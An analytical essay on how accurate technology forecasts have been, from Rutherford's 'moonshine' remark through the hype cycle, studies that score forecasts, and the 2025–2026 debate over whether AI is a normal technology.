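In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of a nuclear chain reaction within weeks. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced one in December 1942. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. But nobody had yet discovered fission, and he spoke as if nobody would find a better method.

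People close to success have also underestimated how soon it would come. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top player. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one in 2016. In *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey of doctors in 2020, 23 per cent expected that there would never be a useful vaccine against the disease.

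People remember these stories for the same reason they remember "too cheap to meter", so they are weak evidence of how often experts are too pessimistic. But they do weaken the common argument that a forecast must be too optimistic if the leading specialists reject it.

### What the kept promises had in common

Four features seem to recur in the successes: a measurable goal, a principle already demonstrated, steady funding and few obstacles outside the project's control. The table compares four of the successes with four promises that failed.

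| Promise | Measurable goal | Principle demonstrated | Steady money | Few outside obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing by 1970 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Smallpox gone in ten years | Yes | Yes | Barely | No | Ten months late |
| 65,000 components by 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On time for the best chips |
| First COVID-19 vaccines by January 2021 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Early |
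| Shuttle flights for $10 million to $13 million | Yes | Not for cheap reuse | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| US cancer death rate halved by 2000 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| Fifth Generation computers that converse | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Polio gone by 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Failed |

A measurable goal makes a promise easier to check, but it does not seem to make success much more likely. Simon's chess prediction was measurable and came true thirty years late. Funding also does little to distinguish the promises that were kept from those that were not. Japan spent what it had planned on the Fifth Generation, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than quadrupled in seven years, but both efforts fell short of their goals. A lack of money can still cause a promise to fail, as it did with WHO's first smallpox programme.

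The presence or absence of outside obstacles is a poor predictor of whether a promise will be kept. The smallpox campaign succeeded even though wars and refugee movements repeatedly brought the disease back to countries that had eliminated it. The early AI researchers failed even though nobody obstructed them.

The kept promises are best distinguished from the missed ones by whether the principle had already been demonstrated, provided that the demonstration covered everything promised. When NASA promised cheaper spaceflight in 1972, it knew how to reach orbit but had never reused a spacecraft cheaply. Polio is the clearest exception. Whole countries had eliminated it before the eradication campaign began in 1988, but the campaign is still running more than a quarter of a century after its deadline.

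COVID-19 vaccines arrived on time or early even though no regulator had previously approved a messenger RNA vaccine for people. Developers reduced the risk by backing several designs at once, but they were also lucky that the virus was a fairly easy target. By contrast, in April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Human trials began in 1987, and after decades of well-funded work there is still no effective vaccine, though some of that research helped produce the methods behind the COVID-19 vaccines.

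A demonstrated principle is also much easier to recognise in hindsight. In 1969, the remissions in childhood leukaemia looked to Sidney Farber like a demonstration that drugs could defeat cancer in general.

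## Amara's law and the hype cycle, and what tests since 1995 have found

Solar power fell short of forecasts in 1985 and exceeded them after 2009. Many technologists think this pattern is typical, and they quote Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The research firm Gartner sells a related model, the hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then recover. If either were reliable, many of the broken promises since 1945 would come true later than promised, and disappointed investors would have good reason to wait.

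### Where the saying came from

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978 but gives no source. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found it unclear when or in what context Amara said it, though colleagues suggested the 1960s or 1970s. In a June 2001 email, Richard Dalton of the institute credited Amara, correcting a newsletter that had credited the forecaster Paul Saffo, but added that people at the institute disagreed about Amara's exact words. Atkins (2001) passed the email on to a mailing list in *Amara's law*.

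The idea was in print by 1965, when the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider quoted "a modern maxim" in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He presumably got it from someone else, since he called it a maxim. Bill Gates's 1996 version used two years and ten years, according to the quotations site WIST (2023). These versions are easier to test than Amara's because they specify the number of years.

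### Why Amara's law is hard to test

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the bias to two mistakes by excited people, who forget the mundane reasons why a new technology has little effect at first and overlook how its consequences compound.

In an invented example, 1 per cent of firms use a new machine. A forecaster expects the share to rise by 5 percentage points a year, but it doubles every two years instead.

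| Years from now | Forecast share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 4 |
| 8 | 41 | 16 |
| 10 | 51 | 32 |
| 12 | 61 | 64 |

Amara's law holds here, but the short run lasts almost twelve years. Anyone who checked after ten years would have decided that the forecaster was just too optimistic. If the machine had stopped spreading at 10 per cent, the forecast would have stayed too high.

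Nuclear power forecasts ran opposite to Amara's law. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission slightly underestimated what American nuclear capacity would be 18 years later, and in 1972 it greatly overestimated what capacity would be 28 years later. A defender of the law could reply that the long run hasn't arrived yet, but they could say that in any year.

Whether a forecast fits Amara's law also depends on which of the technology's effects is measured. The forecasts for 2020 in Human Genome News were too cautious about genome data and too hopeful about cures.

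People also tend to apply the law to technologies that survived, such as the internet, and not to those that didn't, such as Concorde. Concorde's makers overestimated it in the short run, and it was retired in 2003. A fair test would need technologies chosen in advance, with a dated forecast and a measure of effect for each.

### How Gartner's hype cycle works

Gartner's model grew out of a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick in a magazine for corporate computing staff. According to David Gerard, a critic of the model, Fosdick observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick wrote that only technologies with a future would grow as their sellers promised.

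The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph in a January 1995 report. Fenn advised companies to evaluate important technologies early in "the inevitable cycle of hype and disillusionment" and to leave minor ones until later (quoted in Word Spy, *hype cycle*). *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes the five stages in detail.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
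| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before there is a usable product |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply and a few adventurous companies run trials |
| Trough of disillusionment | Some trials fail publicly, the press loses interest and suppliers merge or close |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear and users learn what they are good for, starting from well under 5 per cent adoption |
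| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off, at about 30 per cent of the intended users |

Most technologies were supposed to take five to eight years to go through the hype cycle, and slow ones a decade or two. Mark Raskino of Gartner later told The Irish Times, in *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, that a cycle could last 10 to 30 years.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. The Irish Times lists stock market activity, media citations and clients' enquiries among the signals they use. These are reasonable evidence of enthusiasm but weak evidence of progress. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that rising share prices and venture capital investment are poor guides to how innovative an economy is, partly because they leave out start-ups' record losses.

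Linden and Fenn explain that analysts rely mostly on the level of hype in the early stages and give more weight to performance and adoption later. So the curve tracks excitement at first and comes closer to tracking use later, with no common unit for the two. The same technology can also have different positions for different uses. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

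The 2003 report also allows for many exceptions. Text messaging had skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, went through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. "Ghosts" worked but attracted too few users, and other technologies became extinct before reaching the plateau. With so many exceptions, it is hard to think of a history that would count against the model. One of the ghosts was video on demand, which became an ordinary way to watch television within about fifteen years, so Gartner's analysts could not reliably distinguish technologies that had failed from those that were slow to catch on.

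### What the tests found

Researchers have found good evidence that expectations rise and fall. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes a Dutch study by Alkemade and Suurs that analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels from 2000 to 2008. The study found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. But it can't establish a general pattern, because it covered only eight years and three related fuels in one small country.

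Van Lente and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors need. The three hypes had very different shapes, as one would expect, since internet telephony needed little more than software and a connection, while gene therapy had to get through years of clinical trials. The differences show that no single curve fits every technology, but three cases are too few to show how common each shape is.

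Tests of whether technologies follow Gartner's curve have produced worse results for the model. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. They checked three of them, tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner type of coal plant, against counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended an explicit mathematical model, so that analysts would have to measure a technology's position instead of agreeing on it. Seven years is a short time in the energy business, and by Gartner's own account a slow technology might barely have moved, but the criticism of the method doesn't depend on how far the technologies moved.

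Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found mismatches between the records and the model. Because the data came from Gartner, a poor choice of newspapers or search terms can't explain the result. They thought hype was real enough to study, but suggested looking for peaks and recoveries within the older models of how products spread.

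The venture capitalist Michael Mullany ran the simplest test in 2016, when he reviewed the charts of emerging technologies that Gartner had published each year since 2000. Of the more than 200 technologies they named, over 50 appeared in only one year, and just a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as expected. About a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for several years became obsolete before they had any mainstream success. Mullany concluded, as Gerard quotes him, that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

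A technology's disappearance from the charts is weak evidence that it failed, because Gartner also renames technologies, splits them up and stops listing those that have become part of other products. But the gaps are a serious problem for anyone using the charts to forecast. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, with no recorded peak.

In August 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment never come out. If both figures describe the same set of 100 technologies, 50 fall into the trough and 20 of them recover. The other 50 either succeed without a slump or never attract enough excitement to have one.

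These estimates are rough, and they depend on which technologies count as breakthroughs and how long one waits for a recovery. A count made in 2003 would have listed video on demand as a failure. Even so, the estimates would have to be far off to support the usual argument from the hype cycle, that a technology in the trough is bound to recover. On *The Economist*'s figures, that prediction would be wrong more often than right.

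### Gartner's defence and its view of AI in 2026

Gartner's best defence is that it designed the model to help companies decide when to buy. Linden and Fenn mainly advised companies not to adopt a technology because it is fashionable or reject it because it has gone out of fashion. That advice would be sensible even if half of all technologies never recovered. Linden and Fenn also called the hype cycle "a useful educational tool" and recommended other methods for ranking technologies against each other. By 2018, according to Gerard, Gartner's guide to the model included a category for innovations that would never reach the plateau.

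But Gartner's current description of the hype cycle still offers clients a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a forecast. Gartner could publish how often its forecasts came true, which would answer Mullany better than any argument about the model's purpose.

Gartner has often changed where it places AI technologies on the hype cycle. In its 2024 chart, it moved cloud AI services back from the slope to the trough, as THE Journal reported in *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places generative AI, which produces text and images, in the trough. The public summary of the 2026 chart, which Gartner (2026) released on 1 October, does not give a stage for generative AI. According to the summary, companies are worrying less about what the models can do and more about whether applications are reliable and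 worth the money.

Placing AI in the trough is therefore mostly a judgement about the mood of corporate buyers, and AI can improve quickly while that mood is poor. *The Economist*'s base rate is also a doubtful guide to generative AI, which already has far more users than the few per cent that Gartner expects of a technology leaving the trough. Gartner's summary contains one checkable forecast, that by the end of 2027 companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of projects using AI agents.

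### Why factories gained so late from electric motors

Some technologies have a large effect after a long delay, and the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920.

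In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, they often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The shafts still had to turn when only a few machines were working, and a repair to one part could stop the whole line.

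The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shafts. Builders no longer needed heavy frames to support the shafts, and could put the factory on one floor, where materials were easier to move. But these changes usually required a new building, and an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to replace it. Much of the delay was the time it took for old factories to wear out and for engineers to learn how to design new ones.

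David's evidence includes a comparison between industries. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the difference. This fits the explanation well but does not prove it, because industries expanding for other reasons would have built more new factories, which had electric motors. The timing is stronger evidence, since the motors had been on sale for decades before productivity jumped.

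### Computers and unmeasured investment

David was writing about electricity to explain computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year until about 2004, which seemed to support David's comparison. But growth then fell back to roughly its old rate, and much of the early acceleration came from the industry that made the computers.

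Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an explanation based on measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies that adopt a major new technology also have to invest in redesigning their work and training their staff, but national statistics mostly don't count this investment.

Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganising the business around a new computer system, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the company has made something valuable that the statistics omit. When the ten return to their jobs, the improved business produces $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22 per cent from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the uncounted work. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like the letter J.

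Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, and the gap is wider at companies with more software, some of the difference may be the value of reorganised work. With this correction, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. But share prices also reflect market power and investors' excitement, so during a boom the method could count hype as hidden investment.

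Evidence from individual companies partly avoids that problem. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied several hundred large American firms and reported in 2002 that computers raised output more where firms had given employees more say over their work and hired more skilled staff. Well-run firms may have done all these things anyway, but the result is what we would expect from David's account of the factories.

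Commentators often overgeneralize from this evidence. MoneyWeek's *The AI boom is on borrowed time* repeats the claim that new technologies "always" show a lag before their wider economic effects. Electric motors and computers did, but economists studied them because they turned out to matter. Before 1920, national statistics could not have shown whether a technology's gains were still to come or would never come. Visits to the few factories that engineers had already rebuilt around small motors would have been more informative.

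## How accurate large sets of technology forecasts have been

Amara's law and the hype cycle are claims about how expectations usually turn out. A more direct test is to collect many forecasts and count how many came true. Researchers have done this several times and found success rates from 3 to 76 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

In 1976 the historian George Wise checked predictions about technology that Americans had made between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did no better than anyone else. People were also significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself.

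### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight judges rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

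The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap long-distance communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of the worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives in mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. Reactor costs had not followed a steady trend that forecasters could use in the same way.

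Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. Alongside their main list of 100 innovations, they gave 25 "less likely" ones, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought every item on the main list was likelier than that, and should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true.

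Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. Nobody asked other experts to rate the same list in 1967, so it is hard to say whether getting 45 right was a good result.

### Predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often placed it 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction, consistent with the common joke that it is always 20 years away. Expert predictions contradicted each other and looked much like earlier ones that had already failed.

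Armstrong and Sotala's sample was narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in a closely related collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also appear to have counted the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists as a single prediction, although most of those surveyed expected to wait more than 20 years. The tendency to predict 20 years may therefore be mostly limited to people who choose to publish a date.

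A new prediction's resemblance to failed ones also doesn't show that it will fail. Someone who predicted every year from 1960 that human-level AI was 20 years away would be wrong for a long time, but would eventually be right if it arrived. Most of the 95 predictions were for dates after 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that forecasters disagreed, but not how accurate most of them were.

### Method and time horizon

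The largest study began at the Tauri Group, an American consulting firm working for the Pentagon. Its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by universities, companies, governments and other sources, but could verify only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). An earlier round had verified 310.

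Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published results from this work in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine features of a forecast, including its subject and the kind of publication it appeared in, and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods gave the best predictions of when it would happen.

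*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 years or more ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of shorter ones. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted waiting time, early or late. The longer forecasts did worse despite having a wider margin, which was six years for something predicted 20 years ahead and three years for something predicted ten years ahead.

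This rule measures timing, so it can count a promise that comes true early as a miss. The American solar cost target of 2011 would be a miss because the industry met it three years early, and the margin on a nine-year forecast is 2.7 years.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too soon, which seems to contradict the common view that forecasters are too hopeful. But the comparison presumably excludes forecasts of things like Drexler's assemblers, because nobody can measure the delay of something that has not happened.

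### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in longer-range forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five sets of writings from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian technologists at the US Army scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76.

The scoring rule explains much of the difference from Fye and colleagues' results. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had proved a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. It did not matter how early this happened, what the system cost, whether any army bought it in quantity or what its use achieved. The rule tested only capability, so NASA's Space Shuttle would have passed easily.

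Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. The better record of information technology forecasts is the most consistent result in these studies. Albright had found a similar gap, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did best, though they could not explain why.

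The study has several weaknesses. Kott and Perconti worked at the Army's research laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. They themselves settled disagreements between the assessors. They dropped forecasts that were too vague to assess and removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest. Some forecasts contradicted each other. One put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another said no ground or air vehicle would have one. Kott and Perconti thought the study's most serious limitation was that they had not counted technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

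### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. He also found it difficult to learn from a study he had commissioned, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts.

Vague wording was one reason. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of users, the forecast was right, because commercial databases that customers searched by telephone line opened in the early 1970s. If it means millions, the result depends on whether one counts France's Minitel network or the internet of 1991, which had a few million users but no central facility. If it means a billion, the forecast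 was wrong, because the internet did not reach that many users until about 2005.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so the share of their predictions that came true usually can't show whether they were overconfident. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50 per cent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90 per cent.

A third problem is the lack of a baseline. Forecasters can build a good record by making only safe predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. Judging their skill requires knowing how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people, would have done on the same questions. Rupert Way and colleagues could make that comparison for solar power because they had decades of prices, but most collections of forecasts cover events that have no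 such record. Fye and colleagues compared forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about world politics, some about events 25 years away, and recording the probabilities they gave. He and his colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but not changes in national borders. Some long-range forecasting is therefore possible, at least about things that change slowly.

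### Two scorings of futurists in 2022

In 2022 the firm Arb Research scored predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work to find out whether past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the distant future. He concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that they were not.

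Arb sorted the predictions into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky excluded the third group when he calculated success rates, but the final column of the table counts it as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the unclear cases (%) | Success rate if they count as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 | 35 |
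| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 | 40 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 | 28 |

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion the same year. He took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right, and Patrick Dixon, the most accurate of the group, got 10 per cent.

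Luu counts a near miss as a miss, but the table shows that this lowers the three writers' scores by only a few points. Luu and Arb differ more in what they count as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to a statement that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Luu would not have scored it, because it would be true whatever happened. He also did not score some predictions that only said an existing trend would grow. Removing easy successes like these lowers the success rate, but nobody has rescored Arb's whole list to find out by how much.

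Arb's grading could also be strict. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and a reader of Karnofsky's article objected that Arb had marked this wrong. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so the prediction was right unless Heinlein meant travel for the public.

Karnofsky and Luu also summarised the same data differently. In 2020 volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reports that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, so about a quarter of the ratings were favourable, excluding undecided ones. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, rounded to the nearest grade, and found that only 3 of the 105 were true.

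Luu was right that adding up all the ratings is misleading, because the volunteers chose which predictions to rate and some predictions got more votes than others. But his method makes it very hard for a prediction to be rated "true". If 29 people call a prediction true and five call it false, the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true".

Luu's strict reading is the better rule for a promise with a date and a stated result, since investors and governments act on what people promise. Karnofsky was asking whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, so near misses are relevant to his question. But his evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb filled in the writer's average. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were difficult, concerned what technology could do and had a definite date. Of those, 11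 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were unclear.

Luu's sample has its own bias, because people become well-known futurists partly by making startling claims. He applied the same strict rules to the programmer Steve Yegge's 2004 predictions about the software industry and gave them 4.5 out of 9. Yegge was writing about his own field and mostly looked only five to ten years ahead. Luu also chose him because he remembered Yegge's predictions as accurate.

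Checking hundreds of old predictions by hand is slow, and language models may speed up the work. Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a model extract and score predictions from one of Asimov's articles. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched Arb's, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The test was too small to establish much, and faster scoring would not settle which scoring rules to use.

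### How often technologies jumped ahead of their trend

The research group AI Impacts measured how often technologies made decades of progress at once, whereas the studies above measured what people expected. In a study published in 2020, Katja Grace and colleagues examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by 500 metres, the jump would be 100 years.

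The study found ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons produced the largest, a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Others came from the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, and a high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

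Nine of the ten large jumps came between 1858 and 1987. Across 37 trends and 13 decades, that is roughly a 2 per cent chance of a large jump per trend per decade. The rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends where they suspected a jump.

A jump on one measure also may not bring progress on others. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived. The 1858 telegraph cable failed within weeks, and a lasting connection took until 1866. The *Great Eastern*, which laid the 1866 cable, was one of the ten jumps because it was far larger than any earlier ship, but it had lost money carrying passengers.

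## AI claims of 2024 to 2026 measured against this record

It is too early to judge the forecast that AI will fit a century of progress into about ten years. Even Amodei's statement to investors, which has the firmest deadline, cannot be judged until November 2036. But people already disagree about whether past technologies are a good guide to AI, and by December 2026 there were enough results for an interim check.

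### The argument from history

The best-known case that AI will follow the usual path is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that a technology passes through four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and organisations, laws and habits change to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and AI laboratories have little control over the last two.

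In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither an impressive new model nor a disappointing one should change anyone's mind about their argument. They think many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

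Much of the record since 1945 fits this account. Patients with cystic fibrosis waited 30 years after the discovery of the gene for a drug that helped most of them. Factory owners had earlier taken decades to make good use of electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with software that picked the model for the user, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. This complicates their argument, because one update removed an obstacle that had lasted nearly a year, though hospitals and air traffic control systems cannot be changed with a single update.

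### Whether AI is a different kind of technology

The main reply is that AI can speed up research, including research on AI, which electricity and the internet could do only indirectly. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Both groups contributed to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. According to that article, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual yearly growth that followed earlier inventions.

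*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor can't conclude from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is like past technologies. The objection is logically sound, because a process that doubles every year also looks gradual at first.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of it. They say in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. This is a large exception, because the other side predicts such a discontinuity. Narayanan still doubts that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far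 much better AI could loosen the limits outside the laboratory.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can already be tested. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *FutureEval spring results* reports that professional forecasters still beat the bots in a spring tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting world events.) By November the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had written that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The prediction has not quite failed, because matching people is not the same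 as meaningfully outperforming them, but it looks much weaker than it did.

Another common reply is that sceptics choose past technologies because they failed. This objection applies to people who compare AI with the metaverse, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose examples are among the most successful technologies in history. Any bias in their selection is towards technologies that succeeded slowly. COVID-19 vaccines went from a genetic sequence to public use in eleven months, and a list without them would make delay look more inevitable than it is.

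### How forecasts of AI have done

The third reply is that recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, so more scepticism would repeat the mistake. There is a fair amount of evidence on this, but whether it supports the reply depends heavily on what people were forecasting.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of 111 AI questions on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts of events. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, the combined forecast was a range of values with probabilities attached. If forecasters were unbiased, the true value should have landed in the upper part of the range about as often as in the lower part.

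Across all the questions, AI progress was about as fast as forecasters had predicted. But they had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also been slightly too optimistic about economic measures, but chance could explain that error. The forecasts were not very accurate. They scored 0.70 on average, where treating every value in the range as equally likely would score 0, compared with an average of 2.17 for all such questions on the forecasting site.

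Prieto doubted that some of the questions were very informative about AI. The one on computing power, for instance, was about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also had deadlines before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they barely cover the years of fastest progress.

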